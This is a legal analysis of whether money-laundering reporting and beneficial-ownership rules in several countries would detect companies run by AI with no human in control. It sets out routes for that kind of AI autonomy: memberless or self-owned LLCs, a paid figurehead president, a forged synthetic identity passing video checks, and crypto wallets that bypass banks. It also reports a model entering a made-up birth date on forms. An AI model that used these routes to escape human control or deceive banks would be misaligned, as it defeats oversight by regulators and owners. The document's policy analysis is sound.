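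The EU regulation will end the Dutch distinction between "unusual" and "suspicious" in July 2027. Osborne Clarke calls this a key change because firms will have to report on the Article 69 test. That test has no equivalent of the objective indicators, and it moves the first judgment about suspicion from the FIU to the bank. In its overview for parliament, Eerste Kamer's *Overzicht lastenluwe implementatiekeuzes AML-pakket* (2025), the Dutch government wrote that it could not yet say how the change would affect the burden on firms, partly because AMLA had not written its guidelines. The change removes the main way an account like B might be reported under current Dutch law, which is that an analyst finds it odd and leaves the FIU to work out why.

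### Australia's question about identity

Australian banks file "suspicious matter reports" with AUSTRAC, the country's FIU, under the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006. Parliament overhauled the act in 2024, so some of the wording may have changed. Under one of its original triggers, a bank must report if it suspects on reasonable grounds that a customer "is not the person" they claim to be, even if it doesn't suspect a crime. A parallel trigger covers an agent who deals with the bank on the customer's behalf. Other triggers cover information that may be relevant to investigating tax evasion or any other offence against Australian law.

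The owners of accounts A and B are who they claim to be, so the identity triggers do not apply to them. No provision of the act addresses whether the named owner still makes the decisions.

In account C, the company is also what it claims to be, but the trigger for agents might apply. Suppose the bank hears that the manager has died, and the next day it receives a payment instruction through the manager's personal login. The bank now has reasonable grounds to suspect that whoever sent the instruction is not the person they claim to be. It must report, even if it is sure the money is clean. Of the triggers discussed in this section, this one most clearly requires a report because of who is in control, without suspicion of a crime.

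However, the trigger does not cover an AI that uses its own login, as the bank's terms allow, and says, when asked, that it is an AI and that the manager is dead. That AI has not claimed to be anyone else. As under the American rule, an honest AI is less likely to be reported than one that pretends to be human.

### How far each rule reaches

The table ranks the regimes from most to least likely to produce a report because an AI is in control. As before, the ranking covers only cases where the money is lawful and the bank's records were accurate when it made them.

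| Regime | What triggers a report | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Doubt about identity, or information relevant to an offence | No | No | Yes, if the AI acts in the dead manager's name |
| Netherlands, until July 2027 | Possible link to laundering or terrorism, or a listed type of payment | Only for a listed payment, such as €15,000 by card | Same as A | Probably, if nobody answers the bank |
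| EU, from July 2027 | Suspected link to crime or terrorism, including after failed checks | No | No | Probably, if the failed checks make the bank suspect a crime |
| UK and Canada | Suspected laundering or terrorist financing; in Canada, also sanctions evasion | No | No | Only if the bank suspects one of these |
| FATF minimum | Suspected proceeds of crime or terrorist financing | No | No | Only if the bank suspects one of these |

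Based on its wording, the American rule belongs near the top, although it gives the same answers for A and B as the others. The Dutch rule ranks above the EU's because it requires a lower degree of suspicion, but this is also a close call, and AMLA's guidelines could reverse the order.

Account B should worry anyone who hopes to use these laws to track AI wealth. It has a growing balance, no human supervision and a truthful owner, and that combination does not trigger a reporting duty under any of the regimes.

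### What the FIU may pass on

Canada has widened the later step, in which the FIU passes information to other agencies. Its FIU, FINTRAC, may disclose what it holds only as the law provides. It must send information to the police when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the information would be relevant to investigating laundering or terrorist financing, and to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the information would be relevant to "threats to the security of Canada".

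That second duty does not require a laundering offence, but it covers only such threats, which Canadian law defines as espionage, sabotage, covert or deceptive foreign interference, serious political violence and attempts to overthrow the government. A software company that an AI runs lawfully fits none of these, although one that a foreign state secretly directed might. The duty also applies only to information that FINTRAC already has, which, apart from routine reports on large payments, is what banks sent because they suspected a crime.

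The Netherlands has the opposite problem, because a report can reach the FIU and go no further. If the Dutch government added an objective indicator for any account where no human approves the payments, and every bank complied, the FIU would learn about account B. But it makes a transaction available to investigators and the intelligence services only after declaring it suspicious, which it does when its analysis finds "sufficient investigative interest" or clear links to laundering, the underlying offences or terrorist financing.

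The rest of the system suggests that "investigative interest" does not cover an AI just because nobody supervises it, though the phrase sounds broad enough to. The justice minister's June 2026 letter to parliament, *Aanbieding Jaaroverzicht 2025 Financial Intelligence Unit-Nederland* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), describes the FIU's work as tracing money that may be linked to those same crimes, and states that this work will not change in July 2027. Since July 2026, FIU-the Netherlands has been able to make a bank postpone a payment, but only for a potential link to those crimes. If the FIU confirmed that account B was lawful, the report would therefore probably stay in its database.

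The reports would still have some use there. The FIU could tell ministers how many such accounts exist and how fast they are growing. In 2025 it gave ministries a similarly broad warning about large-scale VAT fraud, which it had found by comparing unusual transactions with tax data. If the AI later broke the law, investigators would also have a record of its earlier payments. But until then, the FIU could not give the account's name to an agency that could ask the owner what the AI was doing with the money.

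Australia comes closest to allowing both steps. The 2006 act lets the head of AUSTRAC authorise officials at other government agencies to use its information for their own work, even if they aren't investigating laundering. A report that company C's manager was dead could reach the companies regulator, which has its own interest in companies with no living director. Account B would still go unnoticed, because no Australian bank would have to report it.

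## Who is the customer when no human controls the company?

Account B fell under none of the reporting rules examined so far, and account C was at risk mainly because no human could answer the bank's questions. Banks ask those questions under separate rules on identifying customers, which apply whether or not a payment looks odd. An AI-run company that earns its money honestly could therefore raise no suspicion and still fail to meet the identification rules.

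### What a bank has to find out

When a company opens an account at a US bank, the bank must identify its beneficial owners under 31 CFR 1010.230. The text, in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, defines them by two tests:

- the ownership test covers each individual, "if any", who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company;
- the control test covers one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as a chief executive or managing member.

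The ownership test covers owners "if any", so if five people each own 20% of a company, none reaches 25% and the bank can open the account without naming an owner. The control test has no such exception. FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, customer due diligence guidance that the agency reissued in May 2026, gives the number of beneficial owners as between one and five. The minimum of one is the control person, who must be a human even if a trust holds all the shares. FinCEN expects this person to be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation is run and has access to information about its daily operations.

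Whoever opens a company's bank account certifies, to the best of their knowledge, the names of the people who own or control the company. The bank then verifies that each named person is real, and a photocopy of a driving licence can be enough. It need not investigate who really runs the company, and it may rely on the certificate unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it.

The rule applies to banks, credit unions, brokers, mutual funds and futures firms, so a payment company outside that list has no duty under it. It also covers only customers that are companies or similar entities. If an AI runs a business through its user's personal account, the customer is the user.

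Under FATF's standard on beneficial owners, a bank looks first for humans with a controlling ownership interest, then for anyone who controls the company by other means. If it finds nobody, it falls back on identifying the person who holds the post of senior managing official. The EU regulation that applies from July 2027 keeps this fallback, requiring a bank that has exhausted every means of finding an owner to record that it found none and identify the senior managers. Failing to find an owner is therefore an ordinary outcome in Europe, common with widely held companies, and is not in itself grounds for suspicion. But the fallback only works if somebody holds a senior post. The drafters provided no further step for a company without managers, presumably because they had not encountered such a company.

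### Companies with nobody in charge

Account C lost its human by accident. A founder could also remove the humans on purpose, using a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. The law professor Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested an LLC with no members as a legal structure for software that does business on its own account. The method, as Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets it out, has four steps:

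1. A founder forms an ordinary LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and any relevant intellectual property to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The software can own property and sign contracts through a company it controls. For most business purposes this is equivalent to being a legal person, although only the company is one. The company is still subject to outside law. The state can seek to dissolve it, and if somebody sues and the software can't hire a lawyer, the company loses by default.

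The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected to the fourth step. In an article that Bayern quotes, Scherer wrote that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless", partly because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons. He argued that courts would therefore refuse to recognise such a company. Bayern replied that a definition cannot override a statute's working provisions. New York's statute has a separate section on when an LLC without members dissolves and when it survives, and Virginia's allows for an LLC that has no members when it comes into existence.

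Bayern has the stronger argument about wording, but Scherer's deeper point, that legislators never meant to let software own itself, could still persuade a judge in a real case. The default time limits for finding a new member, set by New York and by the uniform act behind many state statutes, are also a practical obstacle. The uniform act allows 90 days. If the dead manager in account C was also the only member, the company might have to wind up after that, and the bank might never receive notice.

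A founder can largely avoid the dispute by keeping members who have no power. For example, two LLCs can own each other. Or a founder can pay 1,000 strangers a nominal sum to become members, require 990 votes for any change, and pay 20 of the members to promise always to vote no. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the software stays in charge. Bayern argues that only one state needs to permit such arrangements, because other states defer to the law of the place where a company was formed.

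A company that no human controls would find it harder to satisfy a US bank than a sceptical court. Each of the 1,000 strangers owns 0.1% of the company, which is too little for the ownership test to identify any of them. The test also identifies no one when two LLCs own each other. The control test still requires a human who manages the company, and Bayern's designs deliberately have no such person. Such a company might validly exist but be unable to open a US bank account without lying.

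Company registrars are a weaker check. Most countries' procedures implicitly require a person to form a company, as Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, points out in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025). The British form, for example, requires a name and address for each initial shareholder, and an AI has no official name or address. But Bayern's founder is a real person who fills in the form truthfully and leaves afterwards, and company C also had a living manager when it was formed.

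Wyoming went furthest towards accepting such companies openly. In 2021 it passed a supplement to its LLC statute for decentralized autonomous organizations, groups that govern themselves through programs on a blockchain. The supplement let an LLC declare itself "algorithmically managed", meaning those programs managed it. It required that the programs could be updated and provided for dissolving a company that took no action for a year. Amendments in 2022 appear to have returned management to the members, with the programs in a supporting role. Even the 2021 version removed only the need for human managers, and the company was still an LLC with members. The control test that banks apply is federal law, so a Wyoming company would still have to name a human to open an account.

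In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki regards companies without human controllers as a serious danger and expects them to do best in crime, since nobody can imprison them. LoPucki also argues that no single government could regulate them, because companies can easily put themselves under another country's law by merging or converting. Of the eight jurisdictions surveyed, only China and Japan meaningfully restricted such moves.

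LoPucki thinks the best way to detect these companies is to make every company disclose its beneficial owners. An algorithmic company would then have to admit that software controls it or falsely name a human, whom investigators could question. Investigators of criminal companies report that "front men" usually confess when confronted.

A company that earns lawfully faces the same choice and could lose its bank account by being honest. Its one honest way to avoid this is to hire a human manager with real authority.

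### Owning a company without running it

Knobel set out four cases for the Tax Justice Network in May 2025:

- a human controls a company and uses AI to invent a false identity for registering it;
- a human controls companies and uses AI to automate registering them;
- a human registers a company but lets only an AI control it;
- an AI registers a company and controls it, with no human involved.

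Knobel considers fake identities and automated registration to be versions of old problems, such as hired nominees and companies formed in bulk for sale. Cases where an AI really is in control are harder, such as accounts B and C, which both involve companies that a human registered and an AI now runs.

The word "control" is hard to apply to a company run by an AI. If a founder writes a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, Knobel would still call the founder the controller, because the program only carries out the founder's instructions. But an AI with "substantial autonomy" makes decisions that even its developers cannot always predict or explain, and a founder with no technical background who only paid for the service has no actual influence over those decisions. Knobel concludes that this founder could not reasonably be the beneficial owner on the basis of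 control, although the law might still name them because they own the shares.

The owner of account B is like a shareholder who leaves decisions to managers and cannot predict their choices. Both are entitled to the profits and can replace the decision-maker. But a hired manager is a second human, whom the bank would identify under the control test. In account B, the ownership and control tests both lead to the owner, so the bank's file is accurate but doesn't show who makes the decisions.

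Arbel (2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run, so that the law could tie each AI's actions to a human owner. Account B is close to the arrangement Arbel proposes. That arrangement would help a creditor who wants someone to sue, but it would help an agency count AI-controlled balances only if banks recorded which of their customers were A-corps.

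Knobel would instead widen the definition of a beneficial owner to include anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already considers the right to receive dividends. The proposal assumes that humans will keep trying to collect the money, and it works well when they do. If an AI sets up a company after a vague instruction to make money and sends the profits to the person who gave the instruction, the wider definition covers that person. If the AI keeps the profits and spends them on more computing power, the definition may cover nobody.

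Knobel also proposes that every company have at least one accountable human, whom officials would check in person when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. Company B would pass these checks. Company C would have passed at formation, and the manager's death would not lead to a new check unless someone registered a transfer. A yearly check that the named human was alive and still involved would catch C, and might catch B if the official asked what the owner had decided lately.

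### How the US rules shrank

For about a year, the United States had a second source of ownership information, separate from the banks. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021 as part of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, was the first federal law to make companies tell the government who owns and controls them. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2016 FATF had described the lack of timely access to this information as a "fundamental" gap. Because the duty fell on companies, it did not depend on a bank noticing anything.

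FinCEN's rule under the Act took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Courts blocked it several times over the following winter, and the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies in March 2025. An interim rule that month exempted every company formed in the United States and left only about 20,000 foreign companies covered. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

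FinCEN also announced that it would delete the beneficial ownership information Americans had already reported. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change relieved "millions of law-abiding business owners" without compromising national security.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they claim that FinCEN rewrote the Act to exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) reports that the states have asked the court to halt the deletion, which they expect FinCEN to finish by February 2027. The exemption remains in effect in the meantime.

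State law does little to fill the gap. New York's LLC transparency law took effect in January 2026, but the accounting firm BDO (2026) explains that the law uses the federal definition and so now covers only LLCs formed abroad.

The loss of these reports matters, but it is easy to overstate. If company B was formed in the United States, its report to FinCEN would have correctly named the owner without mentioning the AI. The database would have been most useful for detecting LoPucki's method, because investigators could have searched it for one person fronting dozens of companies or for a controller who had died.

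Banks still have their own duty to check who owns a company, though FinCEN must now revise that rule too and has already narrowed it. Under an order of 13 February 2026, a bank may limit its ownership checks to three occasions: when a company opens its first account there, when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for a check. FinCEN reasoned that repeating the check at every new account added burden without much protection, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government.

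That is probably right for most companies, but for account C it removes one of the few moments when the bank would have noticed a problem. Suppose the AI has built up $400,000 and wants to move it to a savings account at the same bank. Before February, an individual would have had to confirm that the names on file were still correct, and company C has no individual left to do it. Now the bank can open the second account without asking, and routine reviews of existing accounts do not require it to ask either.

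### What the bank must do about accounts B and C

In account B, the bank has nothing to correct. The owner still holds all the shares, so she meets the ownership test. As the rule is worded, she also meets the control test, because she has a manager's position and legal power and can look at the company's records whenever she likes. Her failure to use that power arguably falls short of what FinCEN expects of a control person, but if the bank found out and asked for a better name, there would be none to give. The bank could watch the account more closely but would have no duty to report it.

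Account C is different once the bank learns that the manager is dead, because this calls the information on file into question and the bank has to identify a new control person. The company may still have an owner, since somebody usually inherits the shares, and an executor could solve the problem by taking charge of the company. If no one comes forward, the bank cannot complete the control test.

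A missing controller alone still does not trigger a report. Under the rule as published in the Federal Register (2016), banks must use ownership information as they use other customer information, so it is considered under the ordinary test for suspicion. Banks must have procedures for cases where they cannot form a reasonable belief about who the owners are, which normally means deciding whether to close the account. In 2018 FinCEN advised banks that suspect a customer of evading the ownership checks to consider closing the account or filing a SAR. An AI that tells the bank its manager has died is not evading those checks. The bank will most likely close the account and may not report it to the FIU.

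The AI could try to avoid this by paying someone $200 a month to be the company's president. If she only lends her name, she does not satisfy the rule, because she has no real responsibility for managing the company. FinCEN's guidance also rules out "nominees" and "straw men". Even if no hidden human stands behind her, the control test still requires someone who does have that responsibility. Anyone who certifies her to the bank as the controller, knowing that she isn't, may be committing a crime.

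The bank may rely on the company's certificate unless it knows something that casts doubt on what the certificate says. If the company pays someone to pose as its control person, the bank can therefore meet its own duty even though the company has breached its duty. If the bank later learns of the arrangement, it has to identify the control person again, and it has a reason to suspect evasion.

If the president can read the accounts, refuse a contract and switch the AI off, she is a genuine control person, even if the AI hired her. Many real cases would probably fall in between, with a president who has all of these powers but never uses them. A bank could find out only by asking what she has decided recently, which the rule does not require.

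## Which incidental crimes would make the earnings reportable?

Accounts A, B and C assume that nobody breaks a law. That is realistic for an AI with a willing human owner. An AI without one has to get past an account-opening form that requires a person, and then file tax returns, pay suppliers and keep its computing running for years. Some offence would probably occur along the way, and ordinary reporting duties would then apply even without any rule about AI.

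If a crime produced the income, every later payment from the account involves criminal funds. When the only crime was in how someone opened the account, the bank still has something to report, but the earnings may be lawful.

### When a crime taints the money

Under US money laundering law, proceeds are property "derived", "obtained" or "retained" through crime, directly or indirectly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026). The crime must be one of several hundred federal, state and foreign predicate offences, which include wire fraud and bank fraud. A launderer must know that the money came from some felony, but need not know which one.

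If an AI lies to open a bank account and then sells working code, the money does not come from the lie, because customers would have paid the same amount into any other account. A prosecutor could argue that the company received the fees "indirectly" through the lie, since the account would not exist without it. That argument would turn every deposit in a falsely opened account into criminal proceeds, which seems a stretch when the work was real.

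Lying to the customers is more serious. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud conviction of a contractor who had done the promised painting work but lied about using a disadvantaged business as a supplier. Winning a contract with a lie that matters to the customer can be fraud, even if the customer loses nothing overall. If an AI sells its code as the work of an invented engineer with fifteen years' experience, and the customers would have cared that this was false, all $40,000 a month could be proceeds of wire fraud. If they only wanted working code, the lie is probably immaterial.

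### Lying to the bank

Violating Section 1014 of the federal criminal code is the simplest offence to commit when opening an account. *15.41 False Statement to a Bank or Other Federally Insured Institution*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires that a person make a statement they know is false to an insured bank and intend it to influence the bank. This is a crime even if the lie is unimportant and the bank loses nothing.

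In the fifteen-business trial, Google's model put a made-up birth date on sign-up forms. A person who knowingly did the same on an insured bank's application could be guilty under section 1014, even if nobody at the bank ever looked at the date. A defence lawyer could argue that the section covers only loan and credit applications, because its heading mentions them.

In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the section 1014 offence covers false statements but not true statements that mislead. Leaving out an important fact does not make a true statement false, although context can affect what the statement means.

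Bank fraud under section 1344 is less likely to apply to an AI that only wants somewhere to keep its earnings. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *15.36 Bank Fraud* requires a scheme to deceive the bank and deprive it of something of value. In *United States v. Yates* (2021), the same court ruled that depriving a bank of "accurate information" is not enough. An AI that lies to open an account and then deposits its own money takes nothing of value from the bank unless it uses the same lie to get a credit card or a loan.

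A second form of bank fraud involves getting money from a bank by false statements. The Ninth Circuit's *15.39 Bank Fraud* explains that this form does not require an intent to cheat the bank itself. A lie that leads the bank to pay out someone else's money therefore also qualifies.

Section 1028 covers identity fraud. Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.7 Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*, it is an offence to use another person's identifying details without authority in connection with another federal crime or a state felony. The prosecution need not prove that the other crime took place. Using the details of a completely invented person is not this offence, but making a forged passport is an offence under a different part of the same section.

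### Deepfake identities

Fake customers were a known problem before AI agents had bank accounts. From 2023, banks filed more SARs describing suspected deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI). FinCEN (2024) issued an alert in November 2024, based partly on those reports. Criminals had used generative AI to forge driving licences and passports, sometimes adding stolen personal details to create a "synthetic identity", a partly or wholly invented person. Some had opened accounts this way and used them to receive the proceeds of other frauds.

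According to the alert, banks often found the forgeries only when they reviewed a customer's account-opening documents again. A reverse image search might show that the customer's photo came from an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Other warning signs included a webcam plugin that could play recorded video during a live check, and a device location that did not match the customer's documents. FinCEN asked banks to put the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in their reports so analysts could find them.

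Later figures come mainly from companies that sell defences against this kind of fraud. Sumsub, which checks identities for businesses, reported a 180% one-year rise in sophisticated fraud involving AI-generated identities, deepfakes and coordinated account abuse, according to TRM Labs' *Why crypto crime defense has a context problem, not a data problem*. The category is broad and Sumsub benefits from alarm about it, so the figure is better evidence that such fraud is rising than of how much it rose.

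FinCEN says banks should look more closely when detection software finds AI-written text in a customer's profile or answers. This warning sign would also flag honest AI-run businesses. The owner of account B might let her AI draft every email to the bank, as might millions of people who run their businesses themselves. FinCEN cautions that no single sign is necessarily suspicious, and a bank that looked into account B would find a real owner.

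### Crimes in running the business

Section 1960 prohibits unlicensed money transmission, which the Congressional Research Service describes as transferring funds for customers or other third parties, as a business and more than once. An AI does not commit this offence by paying its own suppliers, even if it makes thousands of payments.

An AI that runs a marketplace could be operating an unlicensed money-transmitting business. If it collects payments from buyers, keeps 3% and passes the rest to sellers, it may need a licence in each state where it operates, depending on exemptions. The defendant must know that they are running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but need not know that the law requires a licence. Mao and colleagues describe payment systems for AI agents that hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers, so some agents may take on this role before anyone has considered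 licensing. If the business was illegal, its fees would be criminal proceeds, and the government could seek to confiscate the money that passed through it.

Structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to avoid a report, is the offence in this group that most clearly applies to lawfully earned money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the money can be lawful and the customer need not know that splitting it is a crime, but they must know that the bank has to report large cash transactions and intend to avoid that report. An AI needs people to carry the cash, so the intent may belong to whoever told them how much to deposit.

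Innocent automated payments can resemble structuring. KPMG advises banks to expect bursts of small purchases from AI agents that shop for the best price, and to distinguish this "healthy automation" from structuring.

Tax evasion has never been a predicate offence for money laundering in the United States, the American Bar Association notes, but prosecutors have used mail and wire fraud charges to treat unpaid tax as criminal proceeds. In *United States v. Yusuf* (2008), a federal appeals court held that tax a business kept by mailing false returns was the proceeds of mail fraud, even though the business had earned the money legally. The legal blog Money Laundering Watch (2017) reported that the Justice Department had a general policy against such charges.

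For account C, the tax return is a problem even if the AI would pay the tax. An officer of a corporation has to sign its federal return under penalty of perjury, and company C's only officer is dead. The AI can either file nothing or sign in the dead manager's name, which makes the return false. If it filed a false return that hid a year's profit of $420,000, the federal tax at 21% would be $88,200, and only that amount would be proceeds under *Yusuf*. The rest would still be lawful income, although a bank could not easily tell the two apart in a single account.

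A bank that suspects tax evasion doesn't have to work out whether the laundering statute applies, because FinCEN's rule refers to violations of federal law in general. Tax crimes count more directly as predicate offences in Britain and the EU than in the United States.

Software that looks for the lowest price can easily pay a sanctioned party by mistake. An AI told to cut its computing bill might choose a cheap provider owned by a sanctioned company. The Treasury can impose civil penalties for this without proving intent, but a criminal case requires a wilful violation. The violation is in the payment, so it does not make the income that funded it illegal. Banks check payees' names against sanctions lists and must report blocked payments to the Treasury's sanctions office, so the government may learn of the payment without a SAR.

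Stolen computing would taint the earnings more directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014) describes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as protecting government computers, bank computers and those connected to the internet from trespass, among other things. If an AI uses a hijacked cloud account to write code and then sells it, the phrase "directly or indirectly" plausibly covers the sales. Stolen model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, raise the same issue if taking them was theft of a trade secret, which is also a predicate offence. The link to each sale is looser, since the AI may have run on those weights for years.

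The Congressional Research Service notes that sending money abroad to promote a predicate offence is laundering, even if the money was earned lawfully. If a person sent $5,000 of account B's earnings overseas to buy stolen logins for a cloud service, that transfer would be laundering.

The offences also vary in how visible they are to a bank.

| Offence | Does it taint the income? | What the bank could see |
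|---|---|---|
| Lying to customers about who does the work | Yes, if the lie mattered to them | Complaints and refund demands |
| Lying or using a false identity to open the account | Probably not by itself | Documents, photos or devices that do not match |
| Unlicensed money transmission | Yes | Payments from many strangers, soon sent on to others minus a small cut |
| Splitting cash deposits | No, but the government can confiscate the money | Repeated cash deposits just under $10,000 |
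| False tax return | Only the unpaid tax | Very little |
| Payment to a sanctioned party | No | A name on a sanctions list |
| Stolen computing or model weights | Probably, more clearly for computing | Software sales with no computing bills |

### Breaking a platform's terms

An AI can break a website's rules without committing a crime. A freelancing site may ban automated accounts, and an AI developer may forbid customers to run its model unattended. An AI that breaks these terms can lose its account and perhaps its unpaid fees, but the breach is ordinarily a matter of contract. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not violate the computer fraud statute by misusing information they are allowed to access. A bank that learned of a breach of terms would have no illegal source of funds to report.

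If the freelancing site requires a passport and the AI uploads a forged one, the forgery is an offence, even though breaking the site's ban on automation was not.

### Can there be a crime if only a machine acted?

Almost all these crimes require knowledge or intent on somebody's part. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* argues that AI agents "cannot form criminal intent" and that investigators should look for the developers, operators and beneficiaries behind them. TRM Labs sells tools for tracing crypto-assets, and its article does not cover cases where those people are dead or never knew.

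The law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through others. If a man gives a sealed package of drugs to a courier who thinks it contains books, the courier is an "innocent agent" and the man is as guilty as if he had carried it himself. A federal statute, 18 USC 2(b), applies the same idea to anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it directly. Someone who tells an AI to open an account with a forged passport is therefore guilty, whatever the AI understood.

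The doctrine applies only if a person wilfully caused the crime. If the owner only told the AI to earn money and it chose to lie, she did not wilfully cause the lie. She may become responsible if she later sees signs of it and avoids looking into them. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts let juries treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge in money laundering cases. Merely failing to supervise the AI, as the owner of account B did, would not normally count as deliberate avoidance.

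No living person is in charge of account C. The company could in principle be a defendant, but courts usually convict companies for what their human employees and agents did. The law is unsettled on whether a program's false statement can establish the company's guilty knowledge. On a strict view, if a dead manager's AI sent a bank a forged letter, there would be no crime, because nobody knowingly made a false statement.

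Despite that argument, a bank would probably still have to report. It must report what it has reason to suspect, and a forged letter gives it reason to suspect a human forger. It cannot establish from its records that no human was involved. Banking regulators' rules, which apply alongside FinCEN's, have also long required banks to report suspected federal crimes of $25,000 or more even if they can't identify a suspect. FinCEN's rule also lets banks voluntarily report civil breaches, which don't require intent.

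If investigators later confirmed that only the AI had acted, the report would be accurate but there might be nobody to charge. Prosecutors could still try to confiscate the money through a civil case against the property, but they would have to show that an offence had occurred.

### Two other versions of account C

Suppose company C never had a real manager. The AI registers the company under an invented name, generates a passport photo, combines it with a stranger's Social Security number, and passes the video check. It then sells working code for $40,000 a month.

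The payments match those of account A, so they don't reveal the false identity. If the bank never looks at the documents again, it may never report anything. But suppose a sharp rise in income leads an analyst to reopen the file, and the photo matches one in a gallery of AI-generated faces. The bank would then find that its customer does not exist, and that the account looks like those in FinCEN's alert that received money from other frauds. It would have to report, because genuine-looking invoices from an invented person are weak evidence that the earnings are lawful. The bank could also rely on the evasion trigger, since identifying customers is a BSA requirement.

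The report would probably describe identity fraud and carry the deepfake label. FinCEN would learn about a fake customer, but the report might not mention that an AI had earned the money, because the bank might not know.

The other version uses the president from the discussion of identification rules, whom the AI pays $200 a month. She uses her own name and driving licence and answers the bank's questions truthfully, so there is no forgery. If she knowingly certifies control that she does not have, *Thompson* does not protect her, because the statement is false. Saying that she is president would be true, and probably outside section 1014 even if it misled the bank.

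Suppose she signed in good faith because she thought the title was enough. The account could run for years without a report, but that could change when an analyst calls and asks who decides the prices. If she says that an AI makes every decision and she is paid for her name, the bank has to correct its records and may suspect that she is a money mule, someone who lends an account to criminals. The bank should file a report unless it can rule out a plan to evade the ownership rules. If it is satisfied that she made an honest mistake, it could close the account and file nothing, or file voluntarily.

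The synthetic identity is therefore easier to report once somebody checks the documents, while the paid president becomes reportable mainly through what she says.

### Which routes stay clean

The incidental crimes mostly arise when an AI tries to use a bank without an honest human. With a willing owner, nobody needs to lie to the bank, and the owner can sign the tax return. Willing owners should be easy to find, as Polsia's paying customers suggest, because the owner keeps the legal right to the profits. An AI that needs an account can therefore do better with an inattentive owner than with a forged passport. This weakens the argument that existing law will catch AI-controlled wealth through incidental crimes, since account B is lawful and easy to set up.

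The other way to earn without committing an incidental crime is to avoid banks. An AI that holds the private keys to a crypto wallet doesn't have to fill in an account-opening form, so it doesn't need to invent an identity. It doesn't need to pretend to be human to its trading partners either. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a draft standard on the Ethereum blockchain that lets programs tell payments started by an agent from those started by a person and apply different limits to each. If customers pay the AI from their own wallets, and it spends the money on services that accept crypto directly, no reporting institution has to handle any of the payments.

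Even if the AI avoids banks, sanctions still apply to the people who pay or get paid, and whoever legally owns the wallet's contents, if anyone does, may owe tax. Avoiding banks also narrows the AI's choice of suppliers. If a supplier will not take crypto, somebody has to convert the money to dollars, usually through an exchange that must identify its customer.

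## Is a bank protected if it reports AI control without suspecting a crime?

Account B is lawful, and no rule described so far requires its bank to report it. If the bank chose to tell the government about the AI anyway, it would be disclosing a customer's private business, and the customer might sue. American law protects banks from this risk when they report possible offences, but probably not when they suspect none.

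### The safe harbor

Congress created the protection, known as the safe harbor, in the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992. The current text, in U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance § 5318*, covers three kinds of disclosure to the government:

- a voluntary disclosure of "any possible violation of law or regulation";
- a disclosure under the subsection on suspicious transactions, which is the legal basis for the SAR rules;
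- a disclosure under "any other authority".

A bank that makes one of these disclosures is not liable to anyone under federal law, state law or a contract, either for the disclosure or for not telling the people named in it. The government can still act against the bank, and FinCEN pointed out in 1996 that the wording does not protect against criminal prosecution.

"Any possible violation" is broad and not limited to money laundering or even to crimes. If the bank thinks that company C has failed to file a tax return, or that its president, who is paid $200 a month, is not a real control person, it has a possible violation to disclose.

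The SAR rule also lets banks report transactions that it does not require them to report. FinCEN added this option to encourage reports on, for example, transactions under $5,000 or a customer's use of a safe deposit box, and it wrote that the safe harbor fully covers such reports. A voluntary report does not have to meet the $5,000 minimum or any of the three triggers, but under the rule, as printed in eCFR, the bank must believe that the transaction is "relevant to the possible violation of any law or regulation".

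### Must the suspicion be genuine?

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a bank must sincerely suspect wrongdoing to be protected. The Eleventh Circuit gave the strictest answer in *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida* (1997). Patricia Lopez's bank had shown federal agents the details of two wire transfers because the agents, who had no warrant, asked for them. The government later took the $270,887 in her account and returned about $162,500 after a settlement. She sued the bank.

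The court held that a bank is protected for disclosing a possible violation only if it has "a good faith suspicion" that someone may have broken a law, though the suspicion can turn out to be wrong. Lopez's complaint did not suggest that her bank had suspected anything. The agents' spoken request did not count as "other authority" because that authority must come from a source of law such as a statute, regulation or court order.

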